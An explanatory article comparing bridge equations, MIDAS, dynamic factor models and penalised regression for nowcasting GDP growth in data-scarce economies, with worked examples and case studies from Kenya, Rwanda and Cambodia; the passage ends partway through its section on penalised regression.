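# Machine learning versus bridge equations for nowcasting GDP in data-scarce economies

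## What a GDP nowcast is and what data-scarce countries have to work with

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. About two thirds of countries measure it every quarter and publish the result weeks or months after the quarter ends. A nowcast is an estimate of GDP growth for the current or just-ended quarter, made before the official figure comes out. Forecasters build it from indicators, which are data series published sooner or more often than GDP, such as monthly electricity use, imports or mobile payments.

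The word "nowcast" comes from meteorology, where since the 1980s it has meant a forecast for the next few hours. Kearns (2025), in *Forecasting the Present in Developing Economies*, traces the economic version to a 2008 paper by Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small. The work behind it began in 2002, when Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether a model with a very large number of data series could help with forecasting. Giannone and Reichlin found that it could, but only for the present, the very recent past and the very near future. Central banks in much poorer countries now produce nowcasts too. Rwanda's, for instance, includes them in the staff briefings before its quarterly policy meetings.

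Analysts disagree about which statistical method suits a country whose data series are short and few, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what such data look like.

### Why GDP arrives late: Kenya's calendar

Compiling GDP takes time because the source data come in slowly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2017) gives two to three months as the usual time for a full set of quarterly accounts. Thirty days after the quarter ends, a statistics office may have only one or two months of data from some monthly sources and must fill in the rest by statistical methods or assumption. It can publish at that point, but it should expect larger revisions later.

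Kenya has better statistics than most low-income countries, but its GDP figures still come out three to four months after the period they cover. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Advance Release Calendar for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2025) lists 30 September for April to June 2025 GDP and 31 December for July to September. It lists no separate date for the October to December quarter, only 30 April 2026 for annual GDP. Consumer prices come out at the end of the month they describe, and official electricity, trade and tourism figures come out about two months after the month they describe.

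The central bank starts gauging a quarter about a week after the quarter ends, Kearns reports, using data on consumer spending, and adds remittances (money sent home by Kenyans abroad) a week later. Trade, money supply, tourism and electricity data follow at around 40 days, less than half the wait for GDP.

The accuracy of early GDP estimates varies. In *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya*, Danov, Giannone and colleagues (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.74% in their last estimate before the release, close to the official figure of 4.9%. Their estimate for the first quarter of 2024 was less accurate, staying at around 6.3% for three months before the statistics bureau published 4.94%. Even a rough estimate can be useful in a crisis. *Real-Time Economic Indicators Help Better Track Activity in Africa* (Choi and Iyer, 2022) describes a nowcast for Botswana that showed output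 falling by about 20% in the second quarter of 2020. The official figure, a fall of 24%, came out in September.

Kenya's delay is close to normal. *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages* (Akbal and Giannone, 2026) reports a median delay of roughly 90 days among countries with quarterly GDP. It lists 30 days for the United States, 60 for India, 259 for Uganda and 289 for Togo. A few entries are hard to believe (4 days for Lesotho, 7 for Cameroon), so the median is more trustworthy than any single country's figure.

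### Mixed frequencies and the ragged edge

Turning Kenya's indicators into a GDP estimate raises two technical problems. The simpler one is mixed frequency, because the indicators are monthly and GDP is quarterly. A forecaster can average or sum each indicator's three monthly values into one quarterly number, or split the indicator into three quarterly variables, one for each month of the quarter. Splitting keeps more information but triples the number of variables.

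The indicators also come out at different times, so the most recent rows of the dataset are missing values. Forecasters call this the ragged edge. The table applies the release lags that Danov and colleagues report to a single date, 21 August 2025. It leaves out coffee and tea exports.

| Series | Days from end of period to release | Latest period available on 21 August 2025 | Correlation with GDP growth in the same quarter |
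|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing managers' index (a survey of firms) | 5 | July | −0.01 |
| Remittances | 11 | July | −0.02 |
| Mobile money | 17 | July | 0.02 |
| Exports of goods | 41 | June | 0.19 |
| Imports of goods | 41 | June | 0.36 |
| Money supply | 45 | June | 0.11 |
| Electricity production | 48 | June | 0.30 |
| Visitor arrivals | 48 | June | 0.38 |
| Vehicle production | 48 | June | 0.35 |
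| GDP | 99 | January to March | |

A forecaster working on the July to September quarter that day has one month of data for the top three series and none for the rest. GDP for April to June is also missing, so the forecaster has to estimate two quarters. Danov and colleagues call the estimate for the earlier quarter a "backcast", though Akbal and Giannone count the recent past as part of nowcasting.

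The last column shows that the three series that arrive first have almost no correlation with GDP growth in the same quarter, and the ones that do correlate with it take six or seven weeks to arrive. Danov and colleagues point out that the survey and remittances tend to move ahead of GDP, which is a reason to keep them. Still, an early nowcast for Kenya relies on weak evidence, whichever algorithm produces it.

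A bridge equation is a least-squares regression of quarterly GDP growth on monthly indicators averaged or summed to quarters. To use it, the forecaster must first predict the indicators for any missing months. Other models also forecast the missing values, but do so internally.

### Few quarters, few indicators, unreliable figures

"Data-scarce" covers three different conditions, and a method that copes with one of them may do nothing for another.

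Many countries have few quarters of GDP data. In July 2024, over half of the world's countries had fewer than 100 quarterly observations, or 25 years of data, and the longest series had around 300, according to *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025). Akbal and Giannone found that in 2025 only 42% of economies had quarterly GDP going back more than 20 years, and 34% published no quarterly GDP. Of the 157 emerging and low-income economies in their model, 66 had only annual figures. Kenya's quarterly series starts in 2009, which gives 67 quarters up to the third quarter of 2025. Calculating year-on-year growth uses up the first four, leaving 63.

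Indicators can be scarce even in countries with many quarters of data. In the data that Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn assembled, India has 92 complete quarters but only 15 usable indicators, while Türkiye has 76 quarters and 55 indicators. Mauritius is short of both, with 40 quarters and 13 indicators. For Kenya, Danov and colleagues found 11 public monthly series, compared with 190,000 for the United States in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. No nowcaster needs 190,000 series, so the comparison overstates Kenya's disadvantage, but 11 leaves very little to choose from. Some statistics offices are adding series of their own. The Ghana Statistical Service's *Ghana 2026 Statistical Product Release Calendar* (2026) includes a monthly indicator of economic growth alongside quarterly GDP.

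The figures may also be unreliable, because statistics offices revise GDP as better data come in. In *Quantifying data revisions using real-time data in South Africa*, Griffin-Ellis, Horn and Steenkamp (2025) found that later estimates of GDP were on average about 0.4 percentage points higher than those first published. For Britain, the Office for National Statistics, in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates* (2026), puts the average revision since 2000 at 0.04 points outside recessions and recoveries. The average size of a revision, ignoring its direction, was 0.2 points. The comparison between the two countries is rough, because their numbers may not cover the same kind of growth rate or the same span of revisions.

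According to *Nowcasting GDP using data revisions in an emerging economy* (2026), data revisions in Peru follow predictable patterns that come mainly from benchmarking, in which statisticians adjust frequent estimates to match more complete accounts. Many low-income countries also have breaks in their data series where the statistical office changed the base year. A model trained across such a break may treat the statistical change as a change in the economy.

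### How to score a nowcast

Nowcasters predict growth, not the level of GDP. If Yₜ is GDP in quarter t after removing inflation, year-on-year growth is

gₜ = 100 × (Yₜ / Yₜ₋₄ − 1).

Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes most of the seasonal pattern. Some studies instead seasonally adjust the data first, then use growth over the previous quarter. Judging models on the level of GDP would make almost any of them look accurate, because GDP changes little from one quarter to the next. If GDP rises from 100 to 105 and a model predicts 104, its estimate of the level is off by about 1%, but it has missed a fifth of the growth.

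A nowcast is only useful if it beats something cheap. The usual cheap option is an autoregressive benchmark, which predicts GDP growth from its own past and ignores every indicator. With one lag, an AR(1), it is

gₜ = c + φgₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where c and φ are numbers estimated from past data and eₜ is the part left unexplained. A more flexible relative, ARIMA, can use several lags, past errors and changes in the series.

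Forecasters then divide the quarters into training, validation and test periods. They fit the model on the training period and use the validation period to choose its settings, such as how strongly to shrink coefficients or how deep to grow a decision tree. They measure errors on the test period, which should play no part in either step. This is easy with 300 quarters, but with only 40, each quarter kept for testing shrinks a training set that is already too small.

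A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the training period that do not recur later. The data for Mauritius, for example, cover 13 monthly indicators and 40 quarters of GDP growth. Using each indicator's three monthly values as separate predictors gives 39 predictors, so a least-squares regression with an intercept has 40 coefficients to fit to 40 quarters. Unless some of the predictors duplicate each other, the regression will reproduce GDP growth in every past quarter exactly, even if the indicators are random numbers. Its zero training error is therefore no evidence that the next nowcast will be accurate.

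Most nowcasting studies use a pseudo-real-time test. The forecaster picks a past date, estimates the model only on quarters before it, nowcasts the next quarter and records the error. The forecaster then adds one quarter to the estimation data and repeats the procedure. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn did this for the 25 quarters from the first quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2024. For Mauritius, whose complete data start in the second quarter of 2014, that leaves 15 quarters of training data for the first nowcast.

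A pseudo-real-time test uses today's revised figures, not the ones forecasters had at the time. Researchers often have no alternative. Danov and colleagues knew of no archive of past data releases for Kenya, so they used revised figures and reconstructed the release dates from September 2021 onwards. They ran the model live from April 2024. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn simplified further by assuming that every indicator for a quarter is out by the time the quarter ends. In Kenya, several of those indicators would not be out until 48 days later. Their test therefore leaves out the ragged edge, and a forecaster working at the end of the quarter should probably expect larger errors than theirs.

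The standard measure of error is the root mean squared error. Over n test quarters, with actual growth yₜ and nowcast ŷₜ,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² ].

Relative RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, so a value below one means the model is more accurate. (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn print this formula without the squares, presumably a slip.) Here it is for four invented quarters, the third of them a slump:

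| Quarter | Actual growth (%) | Model | Squared error | Benchmark | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.16 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.16 | 4.7 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 4.5 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 4.00 |

The model's squared errors add up to 5.32. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 1.15 points. The benchmark's squared errors add up to 16.33, which gives an RMSE of 2.02 points. The relative RMSE is 1.15 / 2.02 = 0.57, so the model's typical error is 43% smaller than the benchmark's.

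The model's overall advantage comes from the slump and the rebound, because squaring gives large errors so much weight. In the two ordinary quarters alone, it did worse than the benchmark, with a relative RMSE of 2.0. Any test period that includes 2020 can have the same problem.

### Three answers on offer

A data-scarce country might have 40 to 70 quarters of GDP data, about a dozen indicators, and official growth figures that may be revised by a few tenths of a percentage point after publication. In such a country, does machine learning nowcast GDP growth better than a bridge equation?

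Supporters of simple econometric models say it usually won't. They would use a bridge equation or reduce the indicators to one or a few common factors, so that there are few parameters to estimate. Reichlin takes roughly this view. She told Kearns that sophisticated techniques are usually the wrong place to start when resources are few, and that simple models often perform best.

Penalised linear regression is a conservative form of machine learning. It keeps the linear relationship between indicators and GDP but shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which limits overfitting when a forecaster includes many indicators.

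Nonlinear learners can fit relationships between indicators and GDP growth that are not straight lines. They include tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees; nearest-neighbour regression, which averages growth over the past quarters most similar to the present one; and kernel regression, which also relies on similarity to past quarters. Forecasters hope these methods will catch what a linear model misses when the economy changes direction. Choi and Iyer argue that machine-learning algorithms are often more accurate than traditional methods, especially at these turning points, but a country with 60 quarters of data may have seen only two or three of them.

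## The case for bridge equations and other simple econometric models

In a country with 50 quarters of GDP data, a forecaster has 50 observations from which to estimate how electricity, imports and other indicators relate to growth. Supporters of simple models argue that this is enough to estimate only a handful of coefficients, so they choose models that need no more than that. The bridge equation is one of the oldest of these models and still one of the most common. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses it for its public GDPNow estimate, and the European Central Bank runs bridge equations alongside a dynamic factor model.

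### The two steps of a bridge equation

Baffigi, Golinelli and Parigi (2004), in *Bridge models to forecast the euro area GDP*, wrote the classic account of the method. With a single indicator, the equation is

gₜ = a + b·xₜ + eₜ,

where gₜ is GDP growth in quarter t, xₜ is the indicator's value for the whole quarter, and a and b are least-squares estimates from past quarters. Many versions add last quarter's GDP growth or earlier quarters of the indicator.

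Partway through a quarter, the forecaster cannot yet calculate xₜ. The forecaster predicts the indicator's missing months, usually from its own past values, then aggregates the three months into xₜ and applies the regression.

Suppose electricity production grew by 4% year on year in the first month of the quarter and 3% in the second, and the figure for the third month has not been published. Past monthly data suggest that electricity growth in any month is about 1 plus half of the previous month's growth, so the forecast for the third month is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5%. The quarterly mean is then (4 + 3 + 2.5) / 3 = 3.17%. If the bridge equation is GDP growth = 0.8 + 0.4 × mean electricity growth, the nowcast for GDP growth is 0.8 + 0.4 × 3.17, or about 2.07%.

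The aggregation method depends on the series. Forecasters usually sum flows such as exports, and take the average or the last value of stocks such as foreign reserves. Month-on-month growth rates need to be weighted, because quarterly growth compares the average level of one quarter with that of the quarter before. Schumacher (2014), in *MIDAS and bridge equations*, gives the weights on the five most recent months as 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The first month of the current quarter gets the largest weight, while the third month, whose data arrive last, gets only a ninth of the total.

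The weak point is the forecast of the missing months. If electricity production fell by 2% in the third month, the quarterly mean would be 1.67% and the correct nowcast 1.47%, so the forecaster's nowcast would have been 0.6 points too high. This kind of error is worst when a slump begins, because the monthly equation in the example always predicts a drift back towards 2% growth.

One way to avoid this problem is not to forecast the missing months. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, fit 13 separate bridge equations, one for each week of the quarter, each using only the data released by then. Euro-area industrial production, for example, first appears in the equation for week 9. The drawback is having to estimate 13 sets of coefficients from the same GDP series. In Kenya, the early equations would also contain little except the three promptly published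 but uninformative series.

### One equation with several indicators, or an average of several equations

A forecaster with more than one indicator can put them all into one regression, or fit a separate equation for each and average the nowcasts. Both methods are called bridge equations.

Averaging the forecasts from separate bridge equations is safer than estimating one joint equation, because each separate equation has only two or three coefficients. But averaging can understate the indicators' effects. If two unrelated indicators each add 0.4 points to GDP growth for every point they rise, a joint equation gives each a coefficient of 0.4. Separate equations do too, but averaging their forecasts halves each effect to 0.2. If the two indicators always move together, each separate equation has a coefficient of 0.8, and the average is correct. Averaging therefore suits indicators that mostly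 measure the same thing, such as a dozen series on sales and production.

Schumacher tested single-indicator equations on euro-area growth from 2008 to 2013. The euro area is rich in data, and the test used about 70 indicators, but each estimation window covered only 96 months, or 32 quarters, which is as short as many developing countries' series. For nowcasts made in the quarter's third month, the median bridge equation had an RMSE relative to an autoregressive benchmark of 0.82 in 2008 and 2009, and 1.32 from 2010 to 2013. (Both are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) The ratio rose because the benchmark's RMSE fell from 1.5 points to 0.3 once the recession was over. The bridge equations did not get worse in absolute terms.

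The best indicators also changed from one period to the next. Averages across many indicators performed more consistently and clearly beat the naive benchmarks in both periods. A forecaster with plenty of similar indicators therefore has good reason to average them, and to distrust any single equation that happens to have a good record.

### MIDAS: weighting the months

A bridge equation gives fixed weights to the months. Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, estimates the weights instead. Counting back from the latest month as k = 0, a common formula for the weight on month k is

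wₖ = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²).

Two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, determine the weights, which always add up to one. If both are zero, every month counts equally, as in a plain average. With θ₁ = −0.4 and θ₂ = 0, the latest of three months gets a weight of 47%, the middle month 32% and the earliest 21%. If electricity growth had actually been 2.5% in the third month, the weighted mean would be 2.98%, compared with 3.17% for the plain average, because growth was slowing.

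MIDAS needs three parameters per indicator (θ₁, θ₂ and a slope), however many months it covers. With 12 months of history, this is fewer than the 12 needed to give each month its own coefficient, but with the three months of a single quarter the number is the same. Unrestricted MIDAS, or U-MIDAS, estimates a separate coefficient for each month by least squares. A bridge equation that averages the three months of a quarter is U-MIDAS with the three coefficients forced to be equal.

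MIDAS also relates GDP directly to the monthly data already published, so it doesn't require forecasts of the remaining months. Bridge equations do, which should make their nowcasts more accurate if the monthly forecasting equation is right, but MIDAS is safer if that equation is wrong. Schumacher found no clear winner between MIDAS and bridge equations, either for single indicators or for averages.

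### Two ways to compress many indicators

A dynamic factor model starts from the observation that indicators tend to rise and fall together, and attributes this to a common factor, roughly the state of the economy. With one factor fₜ, it is

xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ, and fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here μᵢ is indicator i's normal level, λᵢ is its sensitivity to the factor, and eᵢₜ is its own noise. A determines how much of the factor carries over from one period to the next, and uₜ is the new shock to the factor in period t.

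Nobody observes the factor, so forecasters estimate it with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that works through the data in date order:

1. Predict this period's factor from the last one.
2. Compare each new release with the value that the predicted factor implies.
3. Move the estimate of the factor part of the way towards the new data, and further for less noisy indicators.

Suppose the predicted factor is 0, with a variance of 1, and an indicator with a sensitivity of 1 has a value of 2. The estimate moves to 1 if the indicator's own noise also has a variance of 1, but only to 0.5 if the noise has a variance of 3. The algorithm skips missing indicators, so it can handle the ragged edge. A regression of GDP growth on the factor then gives the nowcast.

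Regressing GDP on a common factor extracted from monthly indicators suits short GDP series, because the final regression has only a coefficient or two to estimate. The other parameters can be estimated from the monthly indicators, which have at least three times as many observations. However, the factor captures whatever the indicators have in common, which may have little to do with GDP.

The three-pass regression filter, which Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt introduced in 2015, deals with that weakness by using GDP to build the factor. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn describe its three passes:

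1. Regress GDP growth on each indicator separately and keep the slopes.
2. For each quarter, regress that quarter's indicator values on those slopes. The coefficient is the factor for the quarter.
3. Regress GDP growth on the factor, with past growth if wanted.

The second pass runs across indicators, not across time. In the Kenyan example, if every series has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the slopes from the first pass are the correlations with GDP growth: 0.36 for imports, 0.19 for exports and 0.02 for mobile money. In a quarter when imports are one standard deviation above normal, exports are half of one above and mobile money is normal, the factor is about 2.9. If the values for imports and mobile money are swapped, the factor is about −2.9. The average of the three indicators is the same in both cases, but only in the first case is the strongest indicator the one that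 tracks GDP growth most closely.

Forecasters disagree about how well factor models cope with crises. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn cite Bank of England staff who found that a dynamic factor model nowcast world GDP better than MIDAS in crises but worse in normal times. They also cite a 2015 European Central Bank review that found factor models more vulnerable than bridge equations to structural changes such as crises. Both findings could be right, because they cover different economies and compare factor models with different alternatives.

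### What each extra coefficient costs

The statistical argument for few parameters has an exact form. Suppose a forecaster fits a least-squares regression without an intercept, using T quarters and p independent, normally distributed regressors. Let σ² be the variance of the part of GDP growth that the regressors cannot explain. The expected squared error for a new quarter is then

σ² + σ² × p / (T − p − 1) = σ² × (T − 1) / (T − p − 1).

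The first σ² is unavoidable, even for someone who knows the true coefficients. The second term is the extra error from estimating them. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves the result and credits this part of it to a 1983 paper by Leo Breiman and David Freedman. The table shows how far the RMSE exceeds its minimum, σ.

| Regressors | 48 quarters | 24 quarters | 15 quarters |
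|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 13% | 33% | 87% |
| 13 | 18% | 52% | 274% |
| 30 | 66% | no unique solution | no unique solution |

Forty-eight quarters of data are enough for a plain regression on ten indicators, but not on 30. Mauritius has 13 indicators and only 15 quarters of initial training data, so a plain regression on all 13 would have an expected RMSE nearly four times the minimum.

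Leaving indicators out also adds to the forecast error, because whatever they would have explained goes into σ². By the formula, an extra indicator is worth adding to p others only if it explains more than 1/(T − p − 1) of the variance they leave unexplained. With 48 quarters and three indicators already in the equation, a fourth is worth adding only if its correlation with the unexplained part of growth is at least 0.15. With 15 quarters, the correlation must be at least 0.30.

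Correlation between the indicators does not change these figures, as long as no indicator duplicates others exactly. But the formula assumes that quarters are independent of one another and that the true coefficients never change. Neither is true of an economy, so the real penalty is probably larger.

The same theorem could also support the use of large models. Belkin and colleagues show that the error peaks when the number of regressors is close to the number of quarters, then falls as more regressors are added, provided the forecaster picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data. The largest model can even be the best if the indicators are numerous, individually weak and jointly informative. This is little help to Kenya, which has 63 quarters of growth data but only 11 indicators. Splitting them by month makes 33 regressors, too few to get past the peak. And in Belkin and colleagues'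 example, the best model has fewer regressors than observations if the forecaster knows which indicators matter most and adds them in that order. Shrinking the coefficients is a more practical way to handle many regressors.

A stronger objection is that the formula assumes forecasters chose the indicators before looking at the data. In practice they often try dozens and keep the ones that fit, which is a form of overfitting. Among 59 series of random numbers, the one that best fits 48 quarters of GDP growth will typically have a correlation of about 0.36 with it, close to that of Kenya's best actual indicator. An equation with three indicators picked from 59 is therefore more prone to overfitting than its small size suggests.

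Ferrara and Simoni replace hand-picking with a rule. They add each candidate in turn to a regression that already contains the official data, and keep it if its t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is large enough. Anyone can repeat the procedure, and the forecaster controls the rate of false positives by choosing the threshold. A 5% rate would still let through about three of 59 useless series.

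### Explaining a revision

Central banks also like bridge equations because staff can explain them. In the electricity example, once the first month came in at 4%, the forecaster would have predicted 3% for the second month (1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3), which gave a nowcast of 2.07%. The second month's figure matched that prediction, so the nowcast did not change.

If the second month had come in at 1%, the forecast for the third would have dropped to 1.5% and the nowcast to 1.67%. The forecaster could tell the governor that the weak month itself accounts for 0.27 points of the nowcast's 0.4-point fall, and that its effect on the forecast for the third month accounts for the other 0.13. A dynamic factor model allows a similar breakdown by data release, but it is much harder to check by hand.

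The equation also leaves room for judgement. If the forecaster knows that a large factory closed for repairs in the third month, they can replace the 2.5% with a lower figure without changing anything else. Heng, Han and colleagues (2024) think this kind of intervention is necessary, writing in *Nowcasting and Near-Term Forecasting Cambodia’s Economy* that "forecasting is never a mechanical construct from a model". They chose simple methods (bridge equations, MIDAS and U-MIDAS) partly because of the technical capacity of the National Bank of Cambodia at the time. Samoa's central bank uses the same three methods, as Heenan, Lui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nowcasting Real GDP in Samoa*.

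Judgement can make a nowcast worse, and none of these practical arguments shows that bridge equations are more accurate. The evidence on accuracy comes from tests by the central banks that use them.

### Rwanda: bridge equations in the lead

The National Bank of Rwanda used a dynamic factor model for its nowcasts, which had recently had large errors. In *Nowcasting the Real GDP Growth of Rwanda*, two of the bank's economists, Manishimwe and Mikebanyi (2022), tested whether bridge equations or MIDAS would do better.

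They started with 85 series, including business turnover by sector, industrial production, imports and cement, and kept the 59 whose correlation with GDP was above 0.5. They fitted a separate equation for each indicator and averaged the nowcasts from the best equations. The benchmarks were the bank's factor model and an AR(1) fitted to 61 quarters, from 2007Q1 to 2022Q1. Rwanda's GDP growth is very volatile, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points over that period, and the AR(1) had a standard error of 4.1 points.

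Bridge equations had the lowest RMSE in the test period, from the first quarter of 2019 to the first quarter of 2022. Bridge equations and MIDAS both beat the AR(1) and the factor model. Manishimwe and Mikebanyi published the RMSEs for total GDP only as charts. They also forecast agriculture separately, and a model based on agriculture's own past had an RMSE of 2.1 points, against 2.3 for repeating the last value. Adding that forecast to a nowcast for the rest of the economy was less accurate than nowcasting total GDP directly, but they still saw a use for it because staff can adjust the agriculture figure when they know something about the harvest.

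The result is encouraging for bridge equations but weaker than it looks. Manishimwe and Mikebanyi appear to have picked the best indicators by their RMSE in the same quarters they used for the test, which would have given bridge equations and MIDAS an advantage over the AR(1) and the factor model. The comparison between bridge equations and MIDAS is fairer because both had this advantage.

The first round of selection is also doubtful. The paper lists correlations with GDP of 0.99 for electricity production and for industrial turnover. It describes the data as growth rates, but correlations that high are much more typical of levels, because the levels of any two series that grow over time will look closely related. In Kenya, electricity's correlation with GDP growth is 0.30.

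An average of all the models had a higher RMSE than the bridge equations but a smaller error in seven of 12 quarters (the stated test period contains 13). The bridge equations must have had the lower RMSE because they avoided a few very large errors, probably during the pandemic. A central bank may well care most about those quarters, but they are too few to establish a ranking.

### Cambodia: nowcasting a series that does not exist

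Cambodia had no official quarterly GDP when Heng and colleagues built their models with the National Bank of Cambodia, so they split annual GDP into quarters using foreign reserves, broad money and exports, and checked the result with local experts. They then fitted a single equation to 74 quarters, from the start of 2004 to the middle of 2022. The regressors were the previous quarter's growth, Chinese and US growth, private credit, reserves, exports, tourist arrivals and a marker for crises.

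Heng and colleagues acknowledge that reserves and exports help to predict quarterly GDP partly because they were used to construct it. As a check, they built a second GDP series from imports and broad money, neither of which is in the nowcasting equation. With this series, the equation explained 46% of the variation in growth, down from 70%, and the coefficient on exports fell from 0.081 to 0.043. The lower figures are the better guide to how well the indicators track the economy, although the quarterly pattern in the second series is also an estimate.

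They tested the models on the last two quarters of 2022 and compared annual totals with official GDP for 2017 to 2022. U-MIDAS had the lowest RMSE. However, two quarters are too few to rank three models, and most of the annual comparison seems to cover years that were also in the estimation sample, which favors models with more coefficients.

Their final estimates, with data to the end of 2022, show how large that advantage can be. The last column below applies the estimation-error formula to them, counting the intercept as a regressor. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores the search for the best number of lags in MIDAS.

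| Model | Coefficients | Quarters | RMSE in the estimation sample (points) | Expected RMSE in a new quarter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equation | 9 | 63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MIDAS | 17 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| U-MIDAS | 21 | 63 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The bridge equation fits the past worst, but has the lowest expected error in a new quarter, though its lead over MIDAS is negligible.

The coefficients in a small model can still be unstable. While Heng and colleagues were finishing their paper, Cambodia's statistics office revised annual GDP upwards by about a third. Growth rates hardly changed, but in their main equation the coefficient on exports fell from 0.080 to 0.047 and the one on tourist arrivals rose from 0.016 to 0.021. The estimated effect of a 10% rise in exports on quarterly growth fell from 0.8 percentage points to less than 0.5. A forecaster can spot such a change in a nine-coefficient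 equation and investigate the cause, but nowcasts made before the revision will still have used the wrong coefficients.

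## The case for penalised linear regression

A forecaster keeps a bridge equation small by choosing which indicators to leave out. Penalised linear regression keeps more of the indicators but limits the size of their coefficients. Its supporters think 50 or 60 quarters of GDP data are too few for much more complex machine learning methods. The model is still a weighted sum of indicators, so staff can explain a nowcast much as they would with a bridge equation. Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, counts this as one of the method's two main advantages, along with stability when there are many indicators.

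### A bridge equation with a penalty

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise S, the sum of squared errors in the training period. Penalised regression adds a charge for large coefficients. If bⱼ is the coefficient on indicator j, the three main forms minimise:

- Ridge: ½S + ½λ Σbⱼ²
- Lasso: ½S + λ Σ|bⱼ|
- Elastic net: ½S + λ[α Σ|bⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σbⱼ²]

The penalty λ is zero or positive, and a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. In the elastic net, α runs from 0 (pure ridge) to 1 (pure lasso).

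When λ is zero, only ½S remains. Minimising ½S is the same as minimising S, so all three methods give ordinary least squares. A penalised regression on quarterly averages is therefore a bridge equation estimated with a penalty instead of by ordinary least squares. Ferrara and Simoni, for example, estimate their weekly bridge equations by ridge. Even with a penalty, the forecaster still has to handle the ragged edge separately.

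The indicators have to be on a common scale before estimation. Measuring exports in millions of dollars instead of dollars makes their coefficient a million times larger, so the penalty would shrink it much more. Forecasters usually subtract the mean from each indicator, rescale the result, and leave the intercept out of the penalty.

A small example shows how ridge and lasso differ. It has two uncorrelated indicators, each scaled so that its squared values add up to one over the training period. Suppose least squares gives them coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1, and λ is 0.2. With the objectives above, ridge divides each coefficient by 1 + λ, which gives 0.42 and 0.08. Lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero, which gives 0.3 and 0. Lasso drops the second indicator because its least squares coefficient is smaller than λ, whereas ridge shrinks coefficients but never drops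 an indicator.

The ½ in front of S matters when comparing studies. *Parameter Proliferation in Nowcasting* (Cashin, Han and colleagues, 2025) omits it from the objectives. A penalty of 0.2 then has the same effect on ridge, but lasso subtracts only 0.1, so its coefficients become 0.4 and 0.

If GDP growth also has unit length, the least-squares coefficients on uncorrelated indicators are their correlations with growth. If Kenya's nine tabulated indicators were uncorrelated with one another, which is unrealistic, lasso with a penalty of 0.2 would keep visitor arrivals, imports, vehicle production and electricity. It would drop exports, which have a correlation of 0.19, and all three series that arrive within three weeks. The fitted model would be sensible, but it would have no data on the current quarter until the quarter's second half.

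### Trading bias for variance

Least-squares coefficients estimated from a short sample can be far too high or too low, even though these errors average out over many samples. Shrinking the coefficients biases them but reduces their variance. A coefficient's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so shrinkage reduces this error when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

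Suppose an indicator's true coefficient is 0.3 and the least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.3, which is common enough with a few dozen quarters of data. Least squares has no bias and a variance of 0.09, so its mean squared error is 0.09. Ridge with λ = 0.2 divides the estimate by 1.2, so its average and standard error are both 0.25. The squared bias is then 0.0025 and the variance 0.0625, which gives a mean squared error of 0.065, 28% less than that of least squares.

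The same penalty doesn't help with a stronger indicator. If the true coefficient is 1 and the standard error is still 0.3, the squared bias is 0.028 and the total error is 0.0903, slightly more than the 0.09 from least squares. In this setting, some positive penalty always beats least squares, and the best one is the variance divided by the square of the true coefficient, which is 1 for the weak indicator and 0.09 for the strong one. But the forecaster doesn't know the true coefficient and has to choose the penalty from past data, which is hard to do well with a short series.

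The cleanest empirical check is to fit the same model with and without a penalty. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) does this in short rolling windows, with models that predict each series from strongly correlated transformations of its own past. Ridge sharply improved the GDP forecasts. It made the unemployment forecasts worse, partly because the selection procedure chose a different model when the penalty was applied. It made almost no difference to forecasts of US share returns, where the selected model was already close to a constant and there was little to shrink. The test used one fixed ridge setting for all the series, so a better-tuned penalty might have done less harm to the unemployment forecasts. None of these models used outside indicators, but the results fit the theory that shrinkage helps when, and only when, least-squares coefficients are unstable.

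### Indicators that move together

Economic indicators overlap a great deal. For example, imports, electricity and vehicle production all rise when business is good. The three penalties handle this overlap differently.

The table gives a second example, in which two indicators have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with GDP growth. All variables have unit length, λ is 0.2 and the elastic net's α is 0.5.

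| Method | Uncorrelated indicators | Overlapping indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.05 |
| Ridge | 0.42 and 0.08 | 0.27 and 0.19 |
| Lasso | 0.30 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.36 and 0 | 0.26 and 0.12 |

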